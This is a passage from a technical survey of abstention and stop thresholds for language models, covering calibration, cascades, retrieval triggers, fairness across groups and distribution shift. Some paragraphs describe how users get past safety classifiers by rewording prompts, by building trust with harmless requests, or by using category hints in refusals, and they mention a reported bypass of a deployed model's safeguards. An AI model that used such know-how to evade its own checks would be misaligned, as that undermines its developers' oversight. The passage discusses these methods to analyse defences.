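Angelopoulos and colleagues demonstrated this on CIFAR-10. One threshold rejected unfamiliar images, and the other controlled how many labels the system listed for the rest. They used 8,000 calibration images to choose thresholds that would, with 90% confidence, wrongly reject at most 5% of familiar images and omit the true label from at most 1% of lists. Because there were about a million possible pairs of thresholds, they tested the pairs in structured sequences instead of relying on a Bonferroni correction. The system stayed within both limits and rejected over 99% of shrunken ImageNet photographs. One of their testing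 schemes broke a limit in 10% of repeated trials, the most that 90% confidence allows.

### One threshold for everyone

*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) found that letting a classifier abstain can widen the accuracy gap between groups even as average accuracy improves. This can happen when the score separates right answers from wrong ones better for one group than for another. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time for users in group A and 70% for users in group B. If the score is informative for A and useless for B, stopping the half of each group's answers with the highest stop scores might raise A's accuracy to 98% while B's stays at 70%. The gap grows from 20 points to 28, and B's users lose half their answers with no gain in accuracy. The paper found that abstention could work well for models that were equally accurate across groups before abstaining.

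*One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026) chose a confidence threshold on English examples to keep the error rate within 5%, then applied it to other languages. On MASSIVE, a set of requests to voice assistants, the error rate ranged from zero in English to 11% in Albanian, and exceeded 5% in 12 of 51 languages. Some of those 12 results may be due to chance, because there were only 67 held-out requests per language. On XNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, the error rate exceeded 5% in all 15 languages.

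Fixing this with a separate threshold for each language takes many labels. With 83 tuning examples per language on MASSIVE, the error rate exceeded the 5% limit in 47% of cases over repeated random splits, and coverage still differed between languages. None of the separate thresholds could be certified at 90% confidence, because testing in a fixed order from the strictest threshold, 0.99, requires 45 answers without an error at that threshold, and no language had more than 26 answers there. The paper reports that translating the inputs reduces the gaps between languages.

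Under the binomial bound, certifying a 5% risk with 95% confidence in each of 51 languages takes at least 59 labeled answers per language, or 3,009 in total, even if the system makes no errors. For all 51 certificates to hold together with 95% confidence, the Bonferroni correction raises this minimum to 136 per language, or 6,936 in total. A developer could pool similar languages or topics to reduce the number of labels needed, but each certificate would then cover only the average risk across its pool.

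Percentile thresholds need less data to set for each group. 19 ordinary prompts are enough for a 5% false-stop rate, although with so few the true rate could easily be twice that. These thresholds equalise the false-stop rate across groups but not the error rate of the answers. With a single score and one threshold per group, a developer can usually equalise one of these rates but not both.

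## What the system does after a stop

When a prompt's score crosses the threshold, the system can refuse, or it can take a step that may still lead to a good answer. Which step helps depends on why the score was high.

| Action | What it requires | What it can repair | What it can't repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed refusal | A prepared message | Nothing, but it prevents a bad answer | The user's original problem |
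| Clarifying question | A user who is there to reply | An ambiguous or incomplete request | A fact the model doesn't know |
| Retrieval and a second attempt | A search tool and suitable documents | Missing or outdated knowledge | A false premise |
| Larger or slower model | More computation | A difficult problem | An unknowable future |
| Safer model | A second model that can do less harm | Some of the risk in a harmful request | Missing knowledge |
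| Person | Staff with time and expertise | Most causes | An unknowable future |

A model that searches for why humans use only 10% of their brains may well find a page that debunks the claim, but it still has to challenge the false premise instead of answering the question. No model can look up or work out who will win the 2050 World Cup.

A single score doesn't identify the cause of a stop. Dey, Ounis and McDonald (2026), in *Interpretable Uncertainty for Adaptive Retrieval and Reasoning in Question Answering*, propose estimating two signals from the hidden states in one forward pass. The system retrieves documents if the model lacks knowledge, and has the model reason for longer if its knowledge is ambiguous or contradictory. When the prompt is ambiguous, a clarifying question is probably better, since more reasoning won't reveal which of two people called John Smith the user means.

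### Looking up documents

A stop score for wrong answers estimates p, the probability that the model answers correctly without help. The value of a search depends on how much it raises that probability. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses c, a search that raises the probability from p to q adds (q − p)(1 + c) expected points. With c = 2 and a deduction of 0.1 points per search, a search is worthwhile if it raises the probability by more than 3.3 percentage points. For a question about who will win the 2050 World Cup, p and q are both close to zero, so the score strongly supports stopping, but a search adds almost nothing.

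Retrieval can also make answers worse. *LLM-Independent Adaptive RAG* (2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B with a keyword search engine. Retrieving documents for every question raised accuracy from 28.6% to 41.0% on HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from several documents, but lowered it from 63.6% to 61.0% on TriviaQA. DRAGIN, a method that decides when to search while the model is answering, reached 66.6% on TriviaQA, better than always or never searching, but it called the model an average of 4.1 times per question.

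*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) gives results at several thresholds. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model answered TriviaQA questions and then rated its own answers. If the confidence was below the threshold, the system retrieved documents, had the model answer again, and kept the answer with the higher confidence. The paper also tested a version trained further on the benchmark tasks and on judging its own answers. Without retrieval, the two versions answered 54.2% and 52.5% of questions correctly. The last column below shows the expected gain from retrieving for the same number of randomly chosen questions.

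| Model | Threshold | Questions with retrieval | Gain in accuracy (points) | Gain if chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.01 | 21.5% | 7.9 | 3.8 |
| Original | 0.90 | 30.6% | 10.6 | 5.4 |
| Original | always | 100% | 17.8 | 17.8 |
| Further trained | 0.10 | 1.6% | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Further trained | 0.20 | 19.4% | 8.3 | 3.8 |
| Further trained | 0.70 | 57.6% | 18.8 | 11.4 |
| Further trained | always | 100% | 19.8 | 19.8 |

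When the system runs a search for a fifth to a third of the questions, choosing them by confidence score works about twice as well as choosing at random. With the further-trained model, the system gets 95% of the possible gain while skipping 42% of the searches. The original model's confidence is mostly close to 0 or 1, so moving the threshold from 0.01 to 0.90 barely changes how often the system searches.

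Always retrieving helped here but hurt in the Llama test on the same benchmark, probably because of the documents. *Know When You're Wrong* gives the same accuracy for answers with retrieved context as for the reading-comprehension version of TriviaQA, in which documents come with the questions. A real search engine will often find worse documents.

Skipping searches doesn't always save time, because computing the confidence takes time too. *Know Before You Fetch* found that, at matched accuracy, using confidence to control retrieval increased latency by about 27% with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model and reduced it by about 8% with a 32-billion-parameter one.

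### What a cascade costs

In a two-model *cascade*, a small model handles the easy prompts and passes the rest to a large one. If the small model answers every prompt before the system decides, the average cost per prompt is

small-model cost + stop rate × large-model cost.

A stop before generation also saves the small model's answer on every prompt that the system passes on. If the small model's cost consists of reading the prompt and writing the answer, the average becomes

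reading cost + (1 − stop rate) × writing cost + stop rate × large-model cost.

Suppose the small model spends 1 unit on reading and 9 on writing, and the system stops 30% of prompts.

| Large model's cost | Always use the large model | Stop after the small model's answer | Stop before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 40 | 37.3 |
| 20 | 20 | 16 | 13.3 |

The early stop saves 2.7 units in both cases, which is 7% of the total with the expensive model and 17% with the cheaper one. Using a score that needs an extra pass over the prompt, such as Internal Confidence, reduces the saving by about 1 unit.

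This comparison assumes that both systems stop 30% of prompts. A score computed from the prompt alone is usually less accurate, so a system that relies on one may have to stop more prompts to reach the same quality. Stopping before generation loses its advantage above 33% of prompts with the expensive model and above 55% with the cheaper one. It is therefore most useful when the two models have similar costs or when the small model's answers are long.

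A developer can also combine both kinds of check, as in Wagner's two-threshold policy, and pass any prompt that fails either one to the large model.

The accuracy of a cascade is easy to overestimate. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) points out that the large model's error rate goes up in a cascade, because the small model passes on the harder prompts. Suppose the large model is right on 80% of all prompts but only 60% of those it receives. If the small model answers 70% of prompts and is right on 80% of them, the cascade is right 74% of the time. A developer who used the large model's overall accuracy in this calculation would get 80%.

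As with retrieval, the system should pass a prompt on only if the other model is likely to do better. *Bi-directional Model Cascading with Proxy Confidence* (2025) combines the small model's internal states with an estimate of the large model's confidence that doesn't require running the large model. This reduced the number of prompts passed on by up to 42.5%. In the first example above, that best-case reduction would cut the stop rate from 30% to about 17%, and the cost of a stop after the answer from 40 units to 27.

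### Internal Confidence as the trigger

Chen and colleagues tested Internal Confidence, their weighted average of P(Yes) over layers and positions, as a trigger for retrieving text and for passing a question to a larger model. In the first experiment, Phi 3.8B answered TriviaQA questions from memory if the score was above a threshold and otherwise read web search results supplied with the benchmark. In the second, Phi passed low-scoring questions to Llama 8B.

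They plotted accuracy over a range of thresholds and found the same pattern in both experiments. At some thresholds, the system could skip some of the searches or calls to the larger model without losing accuracy, while at others, skipping more of them lowered accuracy.

Such a trigger can stop the model on many questions it would have answered correctly. Phi's AUROC on TriviaQA was only 0.65. For a rough estimate, suppose the model answers half of the questions correctly, and the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width. If the system stops the model on 300 of 1,000 questions, the model would have answered about 105 of those 300 correctly. With an AUROC of 0.83, which the original Qwen model in *Know When You're Wrong* reached by rating its finished answers, the number falls to about 46.

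An unnecessary search does much less harm than an unnecessary refusal, so a weak score may still be good enough for triggering a search. Stopping early also suits this pair of models. Llama has about twice as many parameters as Phi, so it probably uses only about twice as much compute per token, and stopping Phi before it writes an answer that would be discarded saves a substantial part of the total. But switching between two models of such similar size also limits the gain in accuracy.

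### A hybrid system with four levels

*Improving LLM Reliability Through Hybrid Abstention and Adaptive Detection* (Sharma, Tapas and Patra, 2026) describes a system with five detectors, which cover safety, model confidence, the limits of the model's knowledge, suitability for the context, and repetition. To save time, the system runs fast checks first and uses all five detectors only if those checks are inconclusive.

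| Level | Check | Time | Share of queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keywords and text patterns | under 1 ms | about 70% |
| 2 | Small classifiers | about 5 ms | about 20% |
| 3 | All five detectors | 20 to 50 ms | about 8% |
| 4 | Optional further verification | about 50 ms | about 2% |

This is only partly a pre-generation stop, because in the experiments the language model first wrote a candidate response, which some of the detectors need.

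Sharma and colleagues calculate an average delay of 4.3 milliseconds from the figures in the table, but the measured average was 42.8 milliseconds, about ten times as long. That is still shorter than the delay from running all the detectors on every query (118.3 milliseconds) or from a simulated setup of Guardrails AI, an external filter (450 milliseconds).

The thresholds depend on the subject and on how much the system trusts the user. Compared with a fixed threshold of 0.6, these variable thresholds reduced false stops from 25% to 3% in creative writing and from 15% to 2% in medical conversations. Overall, the share of stops that were correct (precision) rose from 0.75 to 0.95, and the share of bad prompts caught rose from 0.80 to 0.98.

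These results are hard to reconcile with the published rule. The system stops a response when its safety score is below the threshold, which is 0.95 for medicine and 0.70 for creative writing. Both are stricter than 0.6, so they should cause more false stops. The trust term or another detector might explain the improvement, but Sharma and colleagues don't separate their effects. The confidence score, which adds up perplexity, entropy and variance, has a similar problem. Perplexity and entropy rise with uncertainty, so unless the software reverses the score, the rule tends to stop the responses the model is most confident about.

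The evidence is also limited. All the tests ran offline, on benchmark and synthetic prompts with simulated user trust. Judging by the fixed threshold's 15 false stops, precision and detection rate, that test included only about 56 bad prompts. On 600 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, the strictest setting caught every unsafe prompt with a precision of 0.50. If half of the 600 prompts were unsafe, blocking all of them would give the same result.

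### What deployed assistants do

According to Anthropic's documents from 2026, classifiers check every request to its Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 models before the assistant answers, and a less capable model may answer the requests they block. The developer documentation lists four categories of blocked requests: cyber harm, biological harm, help with building competing AI models, and attempts to extract the model's reasoning. Anthropic states that only a decline by a safety classifier triggers the automatic fallback, so an overload or a server error doesn't.

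After a report that users could bypass Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic trained a new content classifier to block the behaviour described. The company said that when a request was blocked, it would notify the user and send the request to Opus 4.8. Anthropic offers similar switching for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 in its web, mobile and desktop apps and its coding tool.

None of these documents describes a stop triggered by uncertainty about whether the answer will be right. They cover only one company, so they don't show how common such stops are elsewhere.

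Good First Issue (2026), a site that lists open programming tasks, describes existing software for building a router that tries one model after another until the log-probability, the top-two margin or another check meets a threshold. It decides whether to try another model after each one has answered. One listed bug is that the router treats a value of zero as missing. A log-probability of zero means complete certainty and a margin of zero means an exact tie, so the bug can hide both the clearest and the least clear cases.

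### False stops and repeated attempts

A false stop costs the user least when another model answers straight away. Even then, the answer may be worse, and on a streaming request the user has to wait for the declined attempt as well. If the fallback model is overloaded, the user of Anthropic's interface gets the refusal after all. One false stop can also affect later requests. For about an hour after a fallback, Anthropic can send requests in the same conversation directly to the fallback model, which avoids repeating an attempt that would probably fail again. (This currently applies only to responses that arrive all at once.)

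The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks "Hello" in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* combines two separate claims in its headline. Anthropic said the safeguards trigger in under 5% of sessions on average, including correct stops. The "hello" comes from Mike Famulare, a disease-modelling researcher, who reported that Fable 5 in the coding tool switched models on the first turn of essentially every session, including one where he typed only "hello!". This is one user's report, but it shows how a service can be nearly unusable for some people even when the average trigger rate is low.

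The rate of false stops is higher per session than per prompt. If each prompt has a 1% chance of a false stop, independently of the others, about 18% of sessions with 20 prompts will have at least one. Keeping that share to 5% requires a false-stop rate of about 0.26% per prompt.

Having a person review every stopped prompt avoids many wrong refusals but takes a lot of time. In the earlier example of a million prompts, MULI stops roughly 18,000. Reviewing them at five minutes each would take about 1,500 hours, more than half of it spent on harmless prompts.

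Users can also reword a prompt until it passes. If a system stops 80% of bad prompts and each rewording is an independent attempt, the chance that at least one version passes is 49% with three versions and 89% with ten. Real attempts aren't independent. Several versions may all fail for the same reason, which lowers these chances, while a user who learns from each refusal can raise them. Rewording helps someone whose harmless prompt the system blocked by mistake, but it can also defeat a stop meant to prevent wrong answers, because a new wording may lower the score without giving the model any new knowledge.

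Explaining a stop helps both legitimate users and attackers. Anthropic's refusals can name the category that triggered the classifier, which lets a biologist see what went wrong but also gives an attacker a hint. A system could make it harder to get past the detector by rewording a prompt if it limited the number of attempts, or if it scored each new prompt together with similar recent ones from the same user. Scoring prompts together means that a false stop also affects the user's next prompts. Sharma and colleagues lower the threshold for trusted users, but an attacker can build up trust with harmless requests first.

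## Failure rates when the prompts change

A developer tunes a stop on one set of prompts and then runs it on others. For example, a homework service that tuned its stop on history questions in September may get mostly chemistry questions by March. The scores of all prompts may shift while good and bad prompts keep their order. The old threshold is then in the wrong place, and setting a new one fixes the problem. If the order itself breaks down, no threshold works well.

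### When only the scores move

Suppose the stop scores of good prompts follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Five per cent of them lie above 1.645, so a developer who accepts 5% false stops puts the threshold there. Users then start to write longer prompts, which are just as easy to answer but raise every score by 0.5. Now 12.6% of good prompts are above the threshold. That share would be 25.9% if the scores rose by 1, and 0.4% if they fell by 1.

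Counting the missed stops shows that the fall is not an improvement. The table is based on the assumptions that bad prompts have a mean score of 2 and the same standard deviation, that they make up a fifth of all prompts, and that all scores move together.

| Change in every score | False stops | Missed stops | AUROC | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 5.0% | 36.1% | 0.92 | 83% | 8.7% |
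| +0.5 | 12.6% | 19.6% | 0.92 | 74% | 5.3% |
| +1 | 25.9% | 8.8% | 0.92 | 61% | 2.9% |
| −1 | 0.4% | 74.1% | 0.92 | 94% | 15.7% |

AUROC is the same in every row because adding a constant to all scores doesn't change their order. Computed separately on each test set, it would be the same for a stop that works and one that misses three quarters of bad prompts. Even a test set that mixes equal numbers of prompts from before and after a rise of 1 in the scores would give an AUROC of 0.90. FPR95 doesn't reveal the problem either, because its threshold is recalculated for each test set. For a fixed threshold, *TriScore* recommends using held-out familiar inputs to set it, for example at their 95th percentile.

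By contrast, the ranking breaks if the good prompts' scores stay the same but the bad prompts' mean score falls from 2 to 0.3. AUROC drops to 0.58, and the old threshold misses 91% of the bad prompts. A threshold low enough to catch as many of them as before would block 52% of the good ones.

Changes like these can happen by accident, but people can also build inputs that move a score across its threshold.

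### What a shift does to a guarantee

With enough labelled prompts, the developer in the first row of the table could certify a selective risk below 10%. That certificate would cover only the old prompts. On the new prompts, where the scores are lower by 1, the risk is 15.7%.

This can happen even if the score of each prompt stays the same. In the earlier example of trivia and tax questions, the risk was 5% only because tax questions, which had a 41% error rate, made up just a tenth of the prompts. If they grow to half of the answers, the risk rises to 21%.

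*Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) proves a limit on the damage. It counts wrong answers as a share of all prompts, including those the system stopped. If the threshold keeps the expected share within α on the old source, the expected share on the new source is at most

α + d,

where d is the largest amount, over all thresholds, by which the share on the new source exceeds the share on the old one. If the model and the way of checking its answers stay the same, d is no larger than the *total variation distance* between the two sources of prompts. This is the biggest difference between the probabilities that the two sources give to any event.

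If prompts of an unknown kind replace a fifth of the old ones, the distance is at most 0.2, so a 5% limit on the failure rate rises to 25%. This is a weak guarantee, and a developer can rarely improve on it without labelled answers from the new source. A developer who has them can use them to set a new threshold.

A measured error rate can exceed the limit even when no shift has broken the guarantee. If the true share of wrong answers is 5%, the share measured on 200 prompts has a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, so a result of 7% could easily be chance. The true share can also exceed the limit for a particular calibration set, because the guarantee covers only the average over such sets.

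*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) tested thresholds after the mix of questions became harder. With one threshold for all questions, the risk exceeded its limit in 31% to 39% of trials, while separate thresholds for each group kept it at or near the limit. The percentages come from a repeat of the test that used a second model's score to define hard questions. The first version used the tested model's own uncertainty score, and that choice alone could make a threshold on the same score fail.

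Separate thresholds can greatly reduce the number of questions a model answers. In another comparison in the same paper, the model answered 85% of questions with a risk of 7.0% when it used a single threshold. With a separate threshold for each combination of subject and difficulty, it answered 48% with a risk of 1.8%. Part of the drop came from the Bonferroni correction for testing many groups, since the model answered 58% without it.

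### From one dataset to another

*Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (Kamath, Jia and Liang, 2020) trained a question-answering model on SQuAD and tested it on mixtures of SQuAD and five other datasets. The model's softmax probabilities were too high on unfamiliar questions. At 80% accuracy, the model could answer 48% of questions when these probabilities decided which to skip, and 56% when a separately trained predictor of errors decided. Training the predictor on the model's behavior on unfamiliar data helped, even when those data came from a different source than the test questions. These figures measure how well each method ranks questions by the chance of an error, but they don't show whether a threshold chosen in advance would have achieved 80% accuracy.

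Two years later, Neeraj Varshney and colleagues compared methods of this kind on 17 datasets. None was consistently and considerably better than maximum softmax probability across familiar, unfamiliar and adversarial inputs.

A more recent paper, *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), tests a method that can stop the model before it writes anything. The prompt lists numbered options and ends with the opening words of an answer. The system reads the model's probabilities for the option numbers and either picks the most probable option or stops.

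The experiments used Qwen models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, fine-tuned to classify news and film reviews and to answer yes/no and science questions. The thresholds were set using held-out examples of these tasks and two further datasets, and were meant to keep selective risk at or below 10% with 90% confidence.

The nine test sets included banking requests with 77 options, financial tweets with 20, and exam questions on many subjects. Others changed how often each news topic came up, or reworded or reordered the options. Three training runs per model give 27 tests, but these aren't independent because the runs share test questions.

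| Model | Score | Coverage | Selective risk | Tests above 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.6B | Maximum probability | 43.4% | 16.0% | 15 of 27 |
| Qwen 0.6B | Learned score | 37.9% | 6.4% | 5 of 27 |
| Qwen 4B | Maximum probability | 55.5% | 7.7% | 5 of 27 |
| Qwen 4B | Learned score | 55.8% | 4.8% | 3 of 27 |

The learned score is a logistic regression on the maximum probability, the top-two margin, the entropy and the number of options. It ranks errors hardly better than maximum probability does, with AUROCs for all the scores between 0.75 and 0.76 on the smaller model and between 0.80 and 0.81 on the larger one. The difference between 15 failures and 5 must therefore come mostly from the threshold. Saeed and colleagues suggest that a single threshold on maximum probability doesn't transfer between tasks with very different numbers of options, whereas the learned score takes the number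 of options into account.

The smaller model also had the second kind of failure on the banking requests and financial tweets. Among the 5% of decisions it was most confident about, 30% to 60% were wrong, so no threshold could let it answer many of these prompts and keep the risk at 10%.

Another test removed the correct option, so every choice was wrong and the system should always have stopped. With the learned score, it stopped in only 36% of cases on the smaller model and 17% on the larger. With maximum probability, it stopped in about 35% of cases on both. The learned score therefore did worse than maximum probability on the larger model in this test, although it was better at keeping within the limit.

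Saeed and colleagues also tried a hidden-state detector, which measures the nearest-neighbour distance from familiar inputs. A predictor based on distance alone had an AUROC for errors of 0.54 on the smaller model and 0.50, which is chance, on the larger one. Adding distance to a fuller version of the learned score increased the number of failures over three risk limits from 16 to 20 on the smaller model and from 9 to 19 on the larger. In the two extra datasets the predictor was tuned on, unfamiliar inputs tended to get wrong answers. That pattern did not hold for a test set that was unfamiliar but easy, and it did not help with exam questions that looked familiar but still got confident wrong answers.

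Energy ranked errors backwards, with AUROCs of 0.25 and 0.20. In this system the logits are already log-probabilities, so energy depends only on the total probability of the valid option numbers. With its sign reversed, energy would have ranked errors about as well as the other scores. The certification procedure found no acceptable threshold for energy, so it blocked every prompt and let no errors through.

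Some low failure counts also come from blocking nearly every prompt, so they mean little without the share of prompts answered. With a 5% limit and thresholds certified only on the familiar tasks, the learned score led to almost no failures, but the system answered only 0% of the shifted prompts on the smaller model and 1.4% on the larger.

Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, calibrated thresholds on one dataset and used them on another. The tasks were finding names in text and answering trivia questions. The scores came from finished outputs, so this doesn't test stopping a model before it answers. On new examples from the calibration dataset, thresholds certified with Hoeffding's inequality exceeded their risk limit in 1 of 261 tests. On a different dataset, with a limit of 10%, they exceeded it in 14 of 16.

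The new datasets were much harder, with average losses of 40% to 84% without a stop. Suppose the model would get a share μ of all prompts wrong, and the system stops a share s. At best, every stopped prompt is one the model would have got wrong. The remaining errors are then μ − s out of 1 − s answers, so keeping the selective risk within α requires

s ≥ (μ − α) / (1 − α).

On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the models got 80% wrong on average. A system with a 10% limit has to stop at least 78% of these questions, even if its score separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly. The transferred thresholds that stayed within the limit stopped nearly every question. The 14 failures therefore show mainly that thresholds from easier data let through far too many questions, and they are weaker evidence about the quality of the scores.

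### What image benchmarks measure

Tests on unfamiliar inputs are most standardised for image classifiers. *Anti-Coherence Regularized Absolute Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Kim, Yoon and Jin, 2026) and *TriScore* both use OpenOOD, a benchmark in which the familiar images belong to the 1,000 categories of ImageNet. The *near* test sets, SSB-Hard and NINCO, contain images of things that are outside these categories but hard to tell apart from things in them. The *far* sets are iNaturalist (photographs of wild species), Textures (surfaces and patterns) and OpenImage-O (mixed photographs).

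The two papers use FPR95 in opposite senses. Kim and colleagues report the rate of missed stops when 95% of familiar images are accepted, while *TriScore* reports the rate of false stops when 95% of unfamiliar images are caught. The table gives percentages averaged over the near and far sets.

| Network | Score | Missed stops, near | Missed stops, far | False stops, near | False stops, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
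| ResNet-50 | Maximum probability | 80.2 | 60.8 | 65.7 | 51.5 |
| ResNet-50 | Energy | 80.7 | 54.4 | 68.6 | 38.4 |
| ResNet-50 | SCALE | 69.9 | 18.4 | 59.8 | 16.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | Maximum probability | 79.0 | 57.3 | 81.8 | 51.7 |
| ViT-B/16 | Energy | 83.3 | 62.5 | 93.2 | 85.3 |
| ViT-B/16 | SCALE | 84.3 | 65.3 | 93.5 | 87.0 |

SCALE multiplies the last hidden layer's activations by a factor before computing the energy score. The factor depends on the ratio of the sum of all activations to the sum of the largest ones. SCALE works well on ResNet-50, whose final activations are never negative. In ViT-B/16, positive and negative activations cancel out in the sums, and SCALE does slightly worse than the plain energy score.

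Kim and colleagues solve this problem by using absolute values, and they also reduce the factor when many activations count against the predicted class. Their detector had the lowest average rate of missed stops over ten networks, but that rate was still 52.8%. Each of the 13 detectors in their main comparison let through more than 74% of the SSB-Hard images on every network.

These rates don't carry over to language models. An ImageNet classifier can't be right about an object outside its 1,000 categories, so it should be stopped on every unfamiliar image, but a language model can often handle an unfamiliar prompt. A language model's logits also stand for tokens instead of categories, and its training data have no clear boundary. The benchmark also favors the detectors, because the threshold comes from the test images and Kim and colleagues chose the detectors' settings using validation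 images that included unfamiliar ones. The finding most likely to apply elsewhere is that a detector can work well on one network and fail on another.

### The evidence in one table

The table also includes several results from earlier sections, such as MULI's drop between chat collections, the failure on legal text, and the transfers to CREPE and clinical records. It gives AUROC where a study set no threshold.

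| Score | Tuned on | Tested on | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability of an option (Saeed and colleagues) | Four tasks and two extra datasets | Nine changed test sets | Risk above 10% in 15 of 27 tests (0.6B) and 5 of 27 (4B) |
| Learned score from option probabilities (Saeed and colleagues) | Same | Same | Risk above 10% in 5 of 27 tests (0.6B) and 3 of 27 (4B) |
| Same learned score | Same | Questions without a correct option | 64% missed stops (0.6B) and 83% (4B) |
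| Hidden-state distance (Saeed and colleagues) | Same | Nine changed test sets | AUROC for errors 0.54 (0.6B) and 0.50 (4B) |
| Confidence in a finished output (Kotte) | One extraction or trivia dataset | Another dataset for the same task | Risk above 10% in 14 of 16 transfers |
| Trained error predictor (Kamath and colleagues) | SQuAD and other unfamiliar data | SQuAD mixed with five datasets | 44% of questions stopped to reach 80% accuracy |
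| Confidence threshold set in English | Voice-assistant requests in English | The same task in 51 languages | Risk above 5% in 12 of 51 languages |
| MULI | ToxicChat | LMSYS-Chat-1M | 69% missed stops at 0.1% false stops |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | A translator's training sentences and web text | Legal sentences | AUROC 0.39 |
| Hidden-state classifier for answerability | SelfAware | False premises in CREPE | AUROC 0.65–0.70 |
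| MetaUE | News questions | Clinical records | AUROC 0.55 |
| SCALE, on images (Kim and colleagues) | ImageNet | Near sets | 70% missed stops (ResNet-50) and 84% (ViT-B/16) |

The rows can't be ranked because the tasks, limits and definitions of failure all differ. They also come from studies designed to find failures, so they can't show how often a stop fails in ordinary use.

### Recalibrating on recent prompts

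If the ranking still holds, a developer can correct the threshold by resetting it on recent prompts. In the invented example, this returns the rates to 5% false stops and 36.1% missed stops, however far the scores have moved.

Setting a new threshold after the prompts change requires the same kinds and numbers of labels as setting the first one. A limit on false stops requires recent prompts that the model should answer, and a limit on the risk requires recent answers that people have checked.

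Checking only the answers that users received won't show whether the threshold has become too strict, because nobody knows how well the model would have done on the prompts it never answered. To find out, the developer can let the model answer a random sample of the stopped prompts without showing users the results, and have people check those answers too. If the stop normally happens before generation, this uses a little of the computation it was meant to save.

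Saeed and colleagues trained the models further on new tasks and certified new thresholds, using 160 labelled examples for each task. On the original tasks, the new threshold gave a risk of 11.6% for the smaller model and 4.7% for the larger one, in one run each. The first figure is above the 10% limit, but chance could easily produce a difference of that size in a test of a few hundred questions.

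Changing the threshold doesn't make the model more accurate on a hard source of prompts. Kotte recommends first measuring the model's error rate on the new source, then using it to calculate the minimum share of prompts that must be stopped. A service that would have to stop three quarters of its prompts probably needs a better model.

A system can also adjust the threshold after every prompt. In *adaptive conformal inference*, a method from 2021, each wrong answer makes the threshold stricter and everything else makes it slightly looser. With a 10% limit, a wrong answer moves the threshold nine times as far as any other outcome, so the threshold settles where one prompt in ten leads to a wrong answer. As in conformal risk control, stopped prompts count as harmless, so a system that answers few prompts can meet the limit even if many of its answers are wrong.

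Kotte reports that this method cut failures under gradual drift from 15 of 25 settings to 1. On the 16 transfers between datasets, it exceeded the limit 14 times, as often as a fixed threshold did. These results are hard to interpret because the update rule, as printed in the paper, makes the system answer more readily after an error, when it should answer less readily. If the experiments used that rule, the results are weak evidence about the method itself.

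Kotte's theoretical result doesn't depend on the direction of the update. If a system gets feedback only on the prompts it answers, and the prompts can change in any way, no procedure that answers anything can guarantee staying within the limit, because it has to answer prompts to find out whether answering is still safe. A monitor that also received labels for the stopped prompts never exceeded the limit on the same 16 transfers. Where the limit could be met, it answered 65% to 97% of prompts. Labels for all prompts are realistic mainly when software can check the answers, as with unit tests for code.

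### Reweighting the old labels

Reweighting lets a developer reuse an old calibration set. The developer weights each old example by how common its kind of prompt is now, divided by how common it was before. This requires enough recent prompts to estimate these shares, but no new labels.

For example, a set of 1,000 old answers might include 900 about trivia, with 9 errors, and 100 about tax, with 41 errors. If the two subjects are now equally common, each trivia answer gets a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 and each tax answer a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5. The weighted error rate is 21%, the correct figure for the new mix. But the estimate depends mostly on the 100 tax answers, so it is about as precise as one from 360 equally weighted answers.

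The calculation assumes that the model is as reliable on each kind of prompt as it was before. This assumption fails if the new tax questions concern a law passed after the model's training. Reweighting also can't help with a kind of prompt that is missing from the old set, since answers to trivia questions aren't evidence about contracts, however they are weighted. Kotte adds that reweighting can't reduce the minimum share of stops, because that depends on how often the model is wrong.

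Saeed and colleagues found a simpler precaution. They set one threshold on labelled data from the familiar tasks and another on labelled data from the two extra datasets, then applied the stricter one to every prompt. Compared with applying the stricter threshold only to inputs that looked unfamiliar, this reduced the number of tests in which the risk exceeded 10% from 4 to 3 of 27 on the smaller model and from 6 to 2 of 27 on the larger. Coverage on the larger model fell from 60.1% to 52.7%. They noticed this rule while analysing the results and say it needs confirmation.

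### Watching the stop rate

The share of prompts that the system stops is easy to monitor because no one has to label the prompts. In the invented example, the system normally stops about 168 of every 1,000 prompts, with a standard deviation of 12. If all scores rise by 0.5, it stops 262, and if they fall by 1, it stops 55. Either change would be obvious within a day on a busy service.

A steady stop rate doesn't prove that the system still stops the right prompts. Suppose it used to stop 12 bad prompts and 4 good ones out of every 100, and now stops 4 bad and 12 good. The rate is 16% both times. To detect such a change, someone has to label a sample of recent prompts from both sides of the threshold.

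Saeed and colleagues compared how often the model chose each option in its last 50 decisions with its usual rates. This check detected 95% to 99% of changes in the mix of correct options, which monitors based on confidence or hidden states missed. It needs no labels during use, and they set the alarm so that at most 5% of unchanged streams would trigger it. These changes did not reduce accuracy, so an alarm is better treated as a reason to label some recent prompts than to shut the service down.

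### Combining scores

A combined score could be more robust if its parts fail on different prompts. *TriScore* combines an energy score with two others, which measure how close an image is to being classified differently and how much the prediction changes when the image is flipped or cropped. It needs familiar images to put the three scores on a common scale, but no labelled unfamiliar images. Its AUROC was at least 0.80 on each of four networks, while four of the 15 single scores fell below 0.70 on at least one network. Combining scores therefore protected against a bad choice of detector, but seven single scores had a higher average AUROC.

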